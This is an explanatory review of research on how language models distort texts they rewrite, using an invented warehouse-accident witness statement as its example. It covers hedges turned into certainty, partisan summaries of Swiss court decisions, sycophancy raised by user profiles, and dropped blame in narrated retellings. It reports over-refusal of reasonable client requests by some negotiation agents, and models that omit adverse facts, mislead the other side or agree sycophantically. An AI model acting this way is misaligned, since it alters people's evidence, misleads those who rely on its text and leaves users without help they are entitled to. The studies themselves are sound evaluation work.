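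These are selected examples. An essay is also supposed to persuade, so a model has more reason to build up an anecdote there than in a statement headed "What happened". But many grievances are partly arguments. If the employee explains what happened and why it was unfair in the same paragraph, a model could easily use the argument to embellish the account of events.

### The neutral essays

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 to have access to GPT-4o mini and 45 to write without it. Among people who used the model heavily, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher in relative terms than among those without access. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge which essays were neutral.

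The heavy-use group had only 27 people, because 28 of the 55 with access used the model lightly or not at all. According to the study's project page, those 27 chose to rely on the model, so the comparison is no longer fully randomised. Someone with no strong opinion about money and happiness might be more likely both to hand the writing to the model and to end up with a neutral essay. The researchers sorted people into groups before analysing the results, which guards against cherry-picking but not against this self-selection. Comparing all 55 with the other 45 would have kept the benefit of random assignment.

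The heavy users mostly had the model write text for them, so the result applies less to editing than to someone who gives a chatbot a few facts and asks for a complaint. If the result carries over to complaints, the chatbot's draft might not contain much of an accusation. The heavy users felt that their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the people who wrote without a model. A claimant could therefore be happy to sign a statement that doesn't sound like them.

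An earlier study found signs of similar unrequested shifts in summaries. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), four now-obsolete models, including GPT-3.5, summarised news interviews and product reviews. Another model labelled each source and summary positive, negative or neutral, and the two labels differed in 21.86% of cases. Most of these changes were to or from neutral, and some may only reflect uncertainty about borderline texts. Favourable product reviews tended to become neutral, while the news interviews shifted in both directions.

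### Why models might all pull the same way

Three companies' models made the same kinds of changes to the personal stories, which suggests a shared cause. Van Nuenen describes a pull towards one register, the language of polished, edited prose. The models may learn this register in training. After a model learns to predict text of every kind, its developers train it on example answers and on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. If the polished answer is usually the one marked as better, the model may come to write that way by default, including when it rewrites someone else's words.

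Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, found evidence of such a default by following ten lines of open models through these stages. They sent each model the same requests in standard, informal and formal English and in several dialects, then measured how far the replies adapted. A score of 1 means the replies differed as much as the requests did, and 0 means they didn't differ at all. In OLMo-2-7B, the score for informal English fell from 0.413 before the later training to 0.009 after the stage that uses pairs of answers, though the model still adapted somewhat to formal requests, at 0.141. That stage lowered the score for informal English in all ten lines.

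When Kou and colleagues asked for a reply in African American English, two of the three model families they checked still produced its features at more than half the rate found in authentic text. The training therefore seems to have changed the models' default behavior more than their abilities, which may be why explicit instructions help a bit. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) had earlier found that models trained to follow instructions adapt less to the style of a conversation than models without that training.

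Both of these studies looked at how models reply. A model that answers slang in standard English could plausibly also turn slang into standard English when editing, but neither study tested this.

Van Nuenen's results offer more direct but not conclusive support. The rewritten stories were easier for an older model, GPT-2, to predict, as they should be if they had moved towards a common style. The effect on contractions was also largest in the transcripts of speech (−1.15), smaller in the Reddit posts (−0.53) and smallest in the more formal written recollections (−0.11). A pull towards edited prose would produce roughly this pattern, since speech differs from it most. But GPT-5.4 on its own increased contractions in the Reddit posts, which had the most to begin with, and that doesn't fit this explanation. Van Nuenen also acknowledges that the study can't separate the effects of the various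 stages of training.

Abdulhai and colleagues instead suspect that training on human approval rewards text that most people find convincing, which would explain why the models' essays became both more emotional and more analytical. They didn't test this either. It might explain the icy road better than register does, because the ice is an extra detail that makes the story more vivid, not just a more formal word for a slippery surface.

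### Which side this drift would help

None of these studies involved a dispute, so the effect on one can only be inferred. These changes would probably hurt whichever side relies more on a first-hand account of who caused what. In a civil claim, that is usually the claimant, who has to prove the case. If a model removes "I saw" and "because" from an injured worker's statement and adds hindsight, the employer benefits, even if the worker asked for the edit.

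Removing a "because" could also hurt the writer. If Dave had written, "I reversed because the foreman waved me back," removing the word would take away his excuse and strengthen the worker's case against him. The effect of invented details is harder to predict, since an icy road would help a driver and "impaired driving judgment" would hurt one.

The effect may also depend on how each side writes. A manager who writes reports for a living already writes much as the models do, while a warehouse worker may write much as they speak. Contractions changed most in the stories closest to speech. Van Nuenen doesn't break down the changes to "I saw" and "because" by type of story, but if they follow the same pattern, the worker's statement would lose more of its evidence than the manager's.

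## Certainty: hedged claims made firm, once and over repeated rewrites

The student whose "perhaps" disappeared is one selected example. To find out how often models change a text's certainty, Belem and colleagues had models rewrite about 1,200 sentences and checked whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original.

### Counting changes in certainty

Let c(x) stand for how certain a text x sounds, from 0 (a pure guess) to 1 (no doubt at all). The change caused by one rewrite is then

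δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds surer than the source, and a negative δ means that it sounds less sure. The certainty distortion (CD) of a whole set of rewrites is the share in which δ isn't zero:

CD = (number of rewrites with δ ≠ 0) ÷ (number of rewrites)

Here are four sentences from the injured warehouse worker, with invented rewrites and invented scores.

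| Source | Rewrite | c(source) | c(rewrite) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I might have stepped over the yellow line. | I stepped over the yellow line. | 0.4 | 1.0 | +0.6 |
| Dave reversed into the shelf. | Dave seems to have reversed into the shelf. | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| I think it was about ten o'clock. | I believe it was around ten. | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| The boxes came down on me. | The boxes fell on me. | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

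Two of the four rewrites changed the certainty, so CD is 50%. One raised it and the other lowered it, so there is no overall tilt. But both changes hurt the worker's case, because he now admits to stepping over the line and sounds unsure that Dave hit the shelf. The formula doesn't account for what a claim is about, so a model could raise and lower certainty equally often and still slant every statement it edits.

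In practice, nobody can score a sentence this precisely. Belem and colleagues instead had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts, without labels showing which was the original, and rate on a five-point scale which sounded more certain. The model rated each pair twice, once in each order, and if the two ratings favored different texts, the researchers counted the pair as unchanged. The model's ratings were closer to the human consensus than a typical person's were.

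### What a single rewrite does

The source sentences were 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The researchers picked half of the X-ray sentences because they contained a hedge. Neither set is testimony. A scientific finding is usually a general claim about the world. A radiologist's sentence is a little closer to testimony, since it reports what one person saw on one occasion, but the radiologist has no fault to admit and no dispute with the patient.

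Five models paraphrased the sentences, rewrote the findings as if for *The New York Times*, and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. The table shows the percentage of rewrites that changed a claim's certainty.

| Model | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
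| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Even in plain paraphrases, the models changed the certainty of more than a third of the scientific findings. Every model did this more often when rewriting the findings as news. Claude and Gemini often used science-journalism phrases such as "Scientists have" and strong verbs like "discovered". By the same measure, human-written news about these findings changed the certainty in 23.9% of cases, but the comparison is loose because the human writers had other information and aims.

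Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, but the balance varied by model and by type of text. GPT-5.4 nano raised and lowered certainty about equally often in the scientific findings, but raised it three times as often as it lowered it in the X-ray sentences. Llama 3.3 raised and lowered it equally often in the findings, and lowered it more often than it raised it in the X-ray sentences. So a court that knows only that "an AI" edited a statement can guess that the edit raised certainty rather than lowered it, but can't be sure.

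Hesitant texts have more room to become firmer than vaguer, so some shift toward certainty is unavoidable. To allow for this, the researchers compared equal numbers of low-certainty and high-certainty findings. Four of the five models firmed up 50% to 75% of the hesitant findings but weakened only 20% to 50% of the confident ones. When the researchers asked the models whether they supported each finding, the answers had almost no relationship to how the certainty changed, so the models weren't just firming up claims they agreed with.

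Bigger models didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 55.7% of its news rewrites, a lower rate than Haiku's, but the full GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than the nano version. The largest model tested from each of the three companies changed the certainty in about 19% to 27% of X-ray paraphrases.

People usually paste in a whole statement, not one sentence, and the results for whole documents look better. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims in academic abstracts and 2% to 5% of the sentences in X-ray reports. In the abstracts, though, they raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. These figures cover only claims that the researchers' method could find in both versions, so they leave out doubtful remarks that the models deleted. Nobody has yet properly checked the method against human readers.

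Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, got a much worse result from 1,200 clinical documents. They asked GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 either to summarise the documents for other clinicians or to rewrite them for patients, then checked how 9,184 phrases such as "possible pneumonia" appeared in the new versions. With a plain instruction, only 33% to 55% of the conditions appeared in the new version. Of those, the models stated 38% to 45% as fact and made only about 2% of them sound more doubtful.

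The 38% to 45% estimate of lost hedges is probably too high. Over a third of the phrases were denials, such as "no pneumonia", and a model that turned denials into diagnoses at close to this rate would be obviously useless. More likely, the automatic matching missed some rewordings. Belem and colleagues found that models made 25% to 30% of the most uncertain X-ray sentences more certain, which seems a safer figure for medical text.

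Witnesses hedge with phrases like "I think" or "sort of", whereas radiologists use phrases like "cannot exclude". *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined this difference in transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos about health. Compressing the transcripts tended to remove conversational hedges, while formal ones held steady or became slightly more common. If the same is true of English testimony, an edit is more likely to remove the warehouse worker's "I think" than a doctor's "possible".

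### Who gains from a firmer claim

A claim is more useful to the person relying on it if it sounds certain. An insurer could cite "I stepped over the yellow line" as a reason to pay less. If the worker instead wrote "I might have stepped over the yellow line, I'm not sure", the insurer would need other evidence, such as camera footage or a colleague's account.

A model that removes every hedge also makes the worker's claim about the forklift's speed firm. The employer will contest that claim, perhaps calling Dave to deny it, but has no reason to contest the admission about the line, which the worker has signed. So the added certainty about the speed may not be accepted at the hearing, while the added certainty about the line probably will be. The worker can still withdraw the admission, but that looks like changing their story.

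### Asking the model to keep the doubt

Belem and colleagues tried adding three instructions to the request: keep the meaning, don't add unsupported content, and don't change the certainty. Together, these reduced average distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrased findings and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites. Only the instruction about certainty brought increases and decreases in certainty roughly into balance.

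That balance is an improvement for someone studying a thousand rewrites. It helps a witness much less, because they have only one statement, and a model's opposite mistake in someone else's doesn't correct the error in theirs.

Du and colleagues also tested a stricter instruction, which told the models to preserve hedged statements. Among conditions that remained in the rewrites, the share that kept their original certainty rose by 7 to 19 percentage points, reaching at most about 63% for summaries and 48% for patient versions. Yet when Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to rate the certainty expressed in a short extract, it chose the right one of five levels 78% of the time, so it could often recognise a hedge that it might not have kept in a rewrite.

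This suggests comparing the rewrite with the original, hedge by hedge, in a separate step. Belem and colleagues propose a similar check that rejects any rewrite that changes how certain a claim is, but they didn't test it.

Setting a model's temperature to zero, as a company might do to get consistent output, increased distortion by 9% to 20% in Belem and colleagues' test, mostly by raising certainty. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely next word, so this result means that the firmer wording is often the most probable one for these models.

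### Rewriting the rewrite

A grievance may pass through several models before anyone decides on it. The employee might ask a chatbot to polish it, an HR manager might paste the result into another tool for a summary, and the company's solicitor might use a third to tidy the summary. Each model receives only the previous version, so it can't restore a hedge that an earlier one removed.

Belem and colleagues imitated this by having each model paraphrase its own output until it had produced five versions, and compared each version with the original. With scientific findings, most of the change in certainty came in the first round. With X-ray sentences, the share made more certain kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. The share made less certain barely changed.

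The X-ray sentences may have kept drifting because they had more hedges to remove. They contained 4.84 markers of uncertainty per 100 words, against 1.54 in the scientific findings. The warehouse worker's original statement is invented, but it has three hedges in 32 words, or about nine per 100. An unsure witness's account may therefore drift as much as the X-ray sentences did, or more. However, the experiment doesn't establish that the density of hedges caused the difference. A real chain of rewrites would also involve different models, different instructions and people who might notice a mistake.

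To see which features of a text keep changing and which settle down, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran much longer chains in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passing 20 texts through 50 rounds with each of six older models. Rude and abusive language vanished quickly, which would matter in a harassment complaint, where the exact insult may be the main evidence. When the instruction was only to rephrase, the texts stayed about as positive or negative as they had been. Some models made texts longer and others made them shorter. Looser instructions, such as taking inspiration from the text, pulled different texts towards the same end state more strongly than rephrasing did.

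Factual accuracy can keep falling for longer. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models rephrase news articles 100 times, and the articles were still losing accuracy at the end. Most of their experiments used translation into another language and back. One article began with a lorry driver who was fined because slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten translations into Thai and back, a bus had been fined $50,000. After 50, the bus was the victim and received $50,000 in compensation.

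In practice, nobody translates a witness statement into Thai and back 50 times. The second version is more worrying because it still looks like a competent report. It has the right driver, vehicle and bend in the road, but the slabs now cause "damage" to the car instead of writing it off, a difference that would matter to an insurer.

Mohamed and colleagues also found that a temperature close to zero almost stopped the loss of facts after the first two rounds, at least in translation between English and French. This finding and the result on certainty can both be true, because the most probable wording may keep the names and numbers but drop the doubt. A company that chose this setting to protect the facts could end up with fewer hedges.

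In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences for 15 rounds. The texts tended to settle into a cycle of two versions, with each text resembling the one from two rounds earlier. Repeatedly polishing a paragraph had the same effect, with a score of 0.86 on a scale where 1 means an exact repeat. Switching between models or instructions didn't break the cycle.

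This stability could mislead somebody checking a statement. Two successive rewrites may match closely only because the models replaced the witness's wording in the first round with wording they tend to reproduce, so a match doesn't show that the text is accurate. The checker would need to compare the latest version with the original.

### University press offices

People also make claims firmer, sometimes for an employer. University press offices, for example, rewrite scientists' findings for institutions that want publicity. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading UK universities with the original papers and 668 news stories.

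They rated the strength of each claim on a seven-step scale whose upper steps run from "associated with" through "might increase" and "can increase" to "increases". Among press releases about studies that had found only a correlation, 33% made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. When a press release overstated causation, 81% of the related news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. Journalists added some exaggeration, but most of it was already in the universities' press releases.

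A stronger claim doesn't necessarily get an institution more news coverage. Of the press releases that overstated a causal claim, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, and that gap could easily be due to chance. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015 in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* and found almost no gap (57% and 56%). But they mention a Dutch study in which exaggerated press releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

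The replication found causal overstatement in 27% of the relevant press releases and confirmed its link with overstatement in the news. It didn't confirm a similar link for health advice, perhaps because the scale counted any new advice as exaggeration, even a sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate, which doesn't distort the paper. Human editors may also respond to criticism. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, report a fall in such claims after researchers began to study them.

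These studies can't show how much of this comes from the universities' interest in publicity and how much from the ordinary habits of people simplifying research. That would require comparing the universities' press releases with ones written about the same papers by people with nothing to gain.

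## Court decisions summarised for one side

*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* is the closest test so far of whether a model's text changes with the client it is writing for. Eunjung Cho, Alexander Hoyle and Yoan Hermstrüwer gave OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal cases and half private disputes. Both models are now well out of date.

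Each model summarised each decision four times. In criminal cases it wrote as a judge, as a prosecutor, as a defence lawyer and with no role. In private cases, lawyers for the plaintiff and the respondent replaced the prosecutor and the defence lawyer. "Plaintiff" means whoever brought the appeal, which may be the party that was originally sued.

The instructions for defence lawyers and private lawyers had the model represent a client in a similar position to one of the parties. It had to give the legal arguments that would help this client, the facts that supported them, and replies to arguments the other side might make. So if a defence summary favours the defence, that is partly because the model was following its instructions.

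### The favourability score

To measure whom a summary favoured, Cho and colleagues used two other models, GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1, in four steps:

1. A model lists the legally relevant facts in the court's decision.
2. A model labels each fact as favourable, unfavourable or neutral for one side, which is the defence in criminal cases and the plaintiff in private ones.
3. A model checks which of these facts appear in the summary. A paraphrase counts, but a fact that has become vague or changed its legal meaning does not.
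4. A short program computes the score:

favourability = (favourable facts kept ÷ all favourable facts) − (unfavourable facts kept ÷ all unfavourable facts)

Suppose a court's decision on the warehouse worker's claim contains ten facts that help the worker and five that hurt. Here are two invented summaries, scored from the worker's side.

| Summary for | Helpful facts kept | Harmful facts kept | Score |
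|---|---|---|---|
| The worker's lawyer | 8 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4 |
| The employer's lawyer | 5 of 10 | 4 of 5 | 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 |

The gap between the two scores is 0.7, which would be a very large party-dependent drift. The gap is more informative than either score because a fair summary doesn't necessarily score zero. If the worker won because Dave had no licence to drive a forklift, any decent summary would mention that, which would move its score slightly in the worker's favour.

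The researchers scored the court's legal reasoning the same way. These are the average scores, where a positive number favours the defence or the plaintiff. Human experts wrote the summaries on Swissblawg, a Swiss law blog.

| Summary | Facts (GPT-4o) | Facts (DeepSeek) | Reasoning (GPT-4o) | Reasoning (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Criminal cases** | | | | |
| No role | +0.047 | +0.048 | −0.044 | −0.061 |
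| Judge | +0.026 | +0.030 | −0.071 | −0.097 |
| Prosecutor | +0.001 | +0.019 | −0.093 | −0.105 |
| Defence lawyer | +0.012 | +0.041 | −0.025 | −0.036 |
| Swissblawg | +0.012 | +0.041 | −0.037 | −0.062 |
| **Private cases** | | | | |
| No role | +0.032 | −0.040 | −0.110 | −0.094 |
| Judge | +0.021 | +0.013 | −0.067 | −0.067 |
| Plaintiff's lawyer | +0.022 | −0.019 | −0.035 | −0.049 |
| Respondent's lawyer | +0.006 | −0.044 | −0.041 | −0.025 |
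| Swissblawg | +0.001 | −0.046 | −0.014 | −0.031 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that the models systematically tailor summaries to roles, choosing content much as a partisan lawyer would. The fact scores support this only weakly. In criminal cases, the summaries written for no particular role favoured the defence more than those written for a defence lawyer. The human experts' summaries scored the same as the defence lawyer's under both models, which may be a coincidence.

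The researchers suggest that a summary written with no assigned role may naturally align with whoever is seeking relief or defending against charges. That fits the criminal cases, but in private cases the two models used as judges disagreed about which side the no-role summaries favoured. Either way, a no-role summary is a poor neutral baseline. *DOCKET* (2026) found a similar imbalance when models wrote public comments on proposed US regulations. For every model tested, the claims in these comments agreed with those of real labour groups less often than with those of industry.

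The scores also depend a lot on how the facts are classified. The defence lawyer's score of 0.012 has a spread of 0.022 across different ways of classifying them, and many other scores are also smaller than their spreads. These spreads don't measure variation between cases, so they don't show whether a gap would reappear in another 200 decisions.

### Swapping only the client

The best comparison is between the plaintiff's and respondent's lawyers, because their full prompts differ only in the word that names the client's side. Any slant from asking for a lawyer's summary should affect both about equally.

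On facts, the plaintiff's summaries scored higher by 0.016 according to GPT-4o and 0.025 according to DeepSeek. Both gaps are in the expected direction but tiny. If a decision contained 20 facts for each side, keeping or dropping one fact would move the score by 0.05. A gap of 0.016 would then amount to about one fact in every three decisions, and 0.025 to one in every two.

On legal reasoning, the gap was 0.006 with GPT-4o as the judge and −0.024 with DeepSeek, so by DeepSeek's scores the summaries slightly favoured the wrong client. The biggest gap between opponents was in the criminal cases, where the defence lawyer's summaries scored almost 0.07 higher on reasoning than the prosecutor's. But the two prompts gave different instructions, because the prosecutor's included Swiss prosecutors' legal duty to investigate evidence on both sides.

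Cho and colleagues don't discuss how the judge's and prosecutor's summaries differ, but this comparison may be closer to an ordinary editing request. Both prompts asked for a summary of the facts and then of the legal arguments, and neither asked the model to help anyone. Yet the prosecutor's summaries were less favourable to the defence than the judge's on all four scores, by between 0.008 and 0.025. This could mean that naming a role is enough to shift a summary slightly. However, the four scores describe the same summaries, so they aren't independent confirmations, and the prosecutor's prompt did mention incriminating facts, which could also explain the difference.

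An earlier check in the paper is less convincing than it looks. OpenAI's o3-mini compared o1's summaries with the Swissblawg ones and rated their bias from 0 to 10. Summaries for the judge averaged about 6.5, and those for defence and private lawyers about half a point more. But the prompt identified the Swissblawg text as neutral and described the other as "tailored to support" a particular role. The rating also counted omissions regardless of whom they helped, so it couldn't distinguish a slant towards the plaintiff from one towards the respondent.

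### The noisy office in St. Gallen

The paper's examples suggest that some of the slant was in the wording, where a count of facts would tend to miss it. In one case, a company heard a loud noise while viewing an office it was about to rent. The landlord's agent blamed the ventilation, said the noise would be dampened, and promised that the landlord would pay for any extra work. The company signed the lease. The noise actually came from a badly installed MRI scanner next door, and fixing it would have been slow and might not have worked. The court held that the company had signed under a fundamental mistake and wasn't bound by the lease. The landlord appealed and lost.

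According to o1's summary for the landlord's lawyer, the agent had given no concrete assurances that every source of noise would be eliminated. According to its summary for the tenant's lawyer, the tenant had relied on the landlord's "express assurances" that the ventilation was to blame and that a quick fix was possible. A lawyer could defend either statement using the same emails. But the summary for the landlord's lawyer omits the promise to pay for extra work and the fact that the landlord lost.

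*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark for AI in court work, treats omission and fabrication as separate kinds of error, because a text with an omission may mislead even if nothing in it is false. In the paper's criminal example, the defence summaries by o1 and Llama leave out that the accused man's appeal failed.

In the lease example, by contrast, Llama argued the tenant's case under both prompts, even when told that it represented the landlord. The published scores combine both models' results, so if Llama often argued for the wrong side, o1's own gap between plaintiff and respondent could be larger than 0.016 or 0.025. One example can't establish how often this happened.

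The slant was much clearer to human readers than in the scores. Three people with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten cases and said whether each looked particularly favourable to the defence or the plaintiff. In the five criminal cases, they judged all the summaries o1 wrote for the defence favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of those it wrote for the prosecutor, though they agreed with each other only moderately. The results for private cases were more mixed.

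The readers probably responded to the arguments as well as to the choice of facts. With o1, the private lawyers' summaries averaged over 700 words, compared with 380 for those with no role, yet they included fewer of the facts. Much of the extra length was argument, often under headings that made the side clear, such as "Legal arguments in favour of our client". An edited witness statement would have no such heading to show readers that it favours one side.

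### When nobody states the role

Cho and colleagues warn that models could infer a user's role from past conversations and adjust their summaries to suit it, even without an instruction like "You represent the employer". They call this "stakeholder drift bias" but didn't test for it.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested something similar with political views. For two weeks, 38 US students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini then explained policies on topics such as immigration, with and without access to a student's conversations, and the student rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Access alone made no significant difference to the ratings. But when a model could correctly infer a student's politics from the conversations, the student rated its explanations about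 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to their own views on a four-point scale.

An assistant could probably infer that someone works in HR more easily than it could guess how they vote. But it is unclear whether the assistant would then edit a worker's statement differently, because the students asked for explanations, not edits.

A stated profile of the user may increase a model's agreement more than a long conversation history does. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models messages designed to elicit agreement with doubtful claims. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the supposed sender directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average. A profile of somebody else had little effect. Without a profile, long conversations that revealed something about a person raised the rate by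 only 1.7 to 2.6 points.

If this carries over to editing, a standing instruction such as "You assist the HR department of a logistics company" would be a bigger risk than earlier chats. The choice of model would matter too, since the profile added 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. But the study used invented people and test messages, and agreeing with a false claim is a cruder failure than choosing which facts to keep.

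### Newer models working for a client

Nobody seems to have repeated the Swiss experiment with current models. The closest test of more recent models is *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), in which 26 models interviewed a simulated client and wrote a legal memo. The 461 cases came from real Chinese and US court decisions. For each case, legal experts prepared two versions of the facts, one as the client saw them and one as the court recorded them. The researchers gave the simulated client only the first version and marked the memo against both.

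GPT-5.5 did best overall, scoring 0.837 out of 1 for collecting the relevant facts but 0.583 for handling them correctly in the memo. Handling them correctly often meant correcting or qualifying what the client believed. Zhang and colleagues treat a large gap between these two scores as a sign that the model has adopted its client's framing. In one dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.95 for collecting facts and 1 for supporting its claims from the interview, but 0.1 for handling the facts. It had accepted the client's theory of underpaid wages without first checking whether the employer owed the bonus.

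Another memo is more worrying for anyone who edits testimony. The client gave short, evasive answers about whether a photo identified someone and where an online report had come from. Kimi-K2.6 treated the photo as identifiable and the report as fabricated. Both readings strengthened the client's case.

Every model interviewed only one side, so this doesn't prove that newer models side with their clients. A memo can also get the facts wrong because the model does legal work poorly. Separating the two explanations would require having the same model interview the opponent as well.

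Researchers who build agents to negotiate for people have mostly worried about too little loyalty rather than too much. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models on tasks such as selling a car without revealing the seller's lowest price. The failures they counted were mainly leaking secrets, giving way under pressure and refusing the client's reasonable requests. Nine models failed in fewer than a fifth of the tests, while three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing too much. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trains small models to protect the interests of whoever they act for and penalises them for leaking information.

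This kind of loyalty doesn't require dishonesty. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) lists candour as a separate duty from loyalty and defines it as making no false factual claims on the client's behalf. But its main measure of success leaves candour out, and its separate candour rate is about misreporting an offer to the client, so an agent that misled the other side could apparently still score well.

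### Partisan summaries and altered testimony

Swiss law expects defence lawyers to emphasise whatever helps the accused, and private lawyers to advance their clients' interests. Cho and colleagues describe one-sided reasoning as a professional norm for advocates. On this view, o1 met the professional standard when it found the landlord's best arguments, while Llama fell short of it.

The other side can answer a partisan summary, as it can any legal argument, because the tenant also has a lawyer, the emails still exist, and anyone can read the court's decision and see who won. The summary is dangerous mainly when it reaches someone who doesn't know which side it was written for, such as a colleague who finds it in the file a month later. It can also mislead the lawyer who asked for it. *BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark of how well models help with legal briefs, warns that models could encourage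 lawyers to write briefs that mislead others, in breach of their duty of honesty. The Swiss prompts for lawyers didn't mention honesty, whereas the advocate's prompt in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* required it.

A witness's account is different because it is the evidence. The tenant's lawyer can produce an email that the landlord's lawyer ignores, but if an edit deletes "I'm not sure" from the warehouse worker's statement, there may be no other record of the doubt, and the other side has no particular reason to look for one.

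Witness statements are selective too, and a solicitor can leave out what the worker had for lunch without anyone calling it tampering. A rough test is whether the worker, asked about each sentence that remains, would say the same thing unprompted. A statement that omits lunch can still pass this test, but one that changes "I might have stepped over the yellow line" to "I stepped over the yellow line" fails.

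The difficult case is a statement that leaves out the yellow line. Every remaining sentence could be what the worker would say, but a reader would misunderstand what the worker knows. If the worker's own solicitor made the cut, the employer's lawyer might uncover it in cross-examination. If the employer cuts the remark about the forklift's speed before sending the statement to an insurer, the only person likely to object is the worker, who may never see the edited version.

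The Swiss results therefore need some care when applied to testimony. A model that shortens 4,000 words to 400 has to leave most of them out, whereas one that tidies three sentences can keep everything. The facts in a court's decision are also undisputed or proven, so they contain few doubts for a model to remove. The experiment measures which established facts a model keeps for a client, not whether it removes words like "might", even though a witness could lose a case over such a word.

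## Blame: news events retold by perpetrators, victims and onlookers

A lawyer summarises an event on a client's behalf, unlike a neighbour or a historian. Park and colleagues had models retell news events in the voices of people with and without a stake in them, then checked whether and how the blame shifted.

The 2,000 English-language articles covered subjects from massacres and fraud to trade and sport. GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 each summarised every article. For each article, one of the three also wrote a version of about 200 words as a story told by one of twelve narrators, such as a victim, the perpetrator, a rescuer or a neutral observer. The prompt asked for a story in the narrator's "voice and emotional tone", vivid enough to fill four storyboard pictures, but told the model not to invent facts. Claude refused 72 of these requests and GPT refused two,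 leaving 1,926 stories.

### Six kinds of distortion

Park and colleagues looked for six types of change. The examples here are invented and use the warehouse accident.

| Type | Original | Retelling |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing Actor | Dave reversed the forklift into the shelf. | The forklift went into the shelf. |
| Causal Fading | The boxes fell because Dave hit the shelf. | Dave hit the shelf. Some boxes fell. |
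| Role Reversal | Dave knocked me over. | I knocked Dave over. |
| Claim Laundering | The foreman says I was over the line. | I was over the line. |
| Selective Omission | The boxes came down on me and broke my wrist. | The boxes came down. |
| Invented Addition | I was standing by the shelf. | I was standing by the shelf with my headphones on. |

Only Vanishing Actor, Causal Fading and Role Reversal count as accountability distortions, but the other types can also shift blame. In the Claim Laundering example, the foreman's accusation becomes the worker's own admission.

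Two judges, both models that hadn't written the text, compared it with the article and looked for each type of change. When a judge found one, it also decided whether the narrator's position warranted it. For instance, a victim may leave out something they couldn't have known, and any narrator may describe their own feelings. But under the judges' instructions, no narrator's position could justify changing who did what to whom, or what caused what. The judges ruled that about a third of the changes were warranted and set those aside, including more than half of the omissions but under 4% of the cases of Causal Fading. Three of the paper's authors later checked some disputed cases by hand and often disagreed about what was warranted.

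A summary has no narrator, so every distortion in one counted as unwarranted. If anything, this rule makes the summaries look worse than the stories.

### Why stories lost more of the blame

Even so, accountability distortions were rare in summaries. On average, the judges found a Vanishing Actor in 1.4% of summaries and 8.3% of stories, and Causal Fading in 2.4% of summaries and 16.9% of stories. Role Reversal appeared in none of the summaries and 1.2% of the stories.

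Some judges were much stricter than others, so the exact percentages aren't very meaningful. Both judges agreed on an accountability distortion in only 6.4% of stories, but that was still far more than the 0.4% of summaries. A word count, which needs no judge, supports the same conclusion. Words that link causes to effects were less than half as frequent in the stories as in the summaries.

Claim Laundering and Selective Omission each appeared in about 44% of the summaries, compared with about a third of the stories. A manager who asks for a summary of the worker's statement may therefore get one that keeps Dave as the driver but presents the foreman's opinion as fact.

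Park and colleagues conclude that accountability distortion depends more on how much freedom the task allows than on how serious the event is. At least one judge found distortion in 40% of the stories about the most serious events and in 23.5% of those about neutral ones, such as trade or sport. For summaries, the figure was never above 9.5%.

Freedom may not be the whole explanation, though, because the story prompt also asked for a narrator, emotion and vivid scenes. The stories were also shorter, averaging 194 words against 304 for the summaries, and a model writing a third fewer words might drop an actor or a "because" just to save space. To separate these causes, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with stories and summaries of equal length, or with stories that have no narrator.

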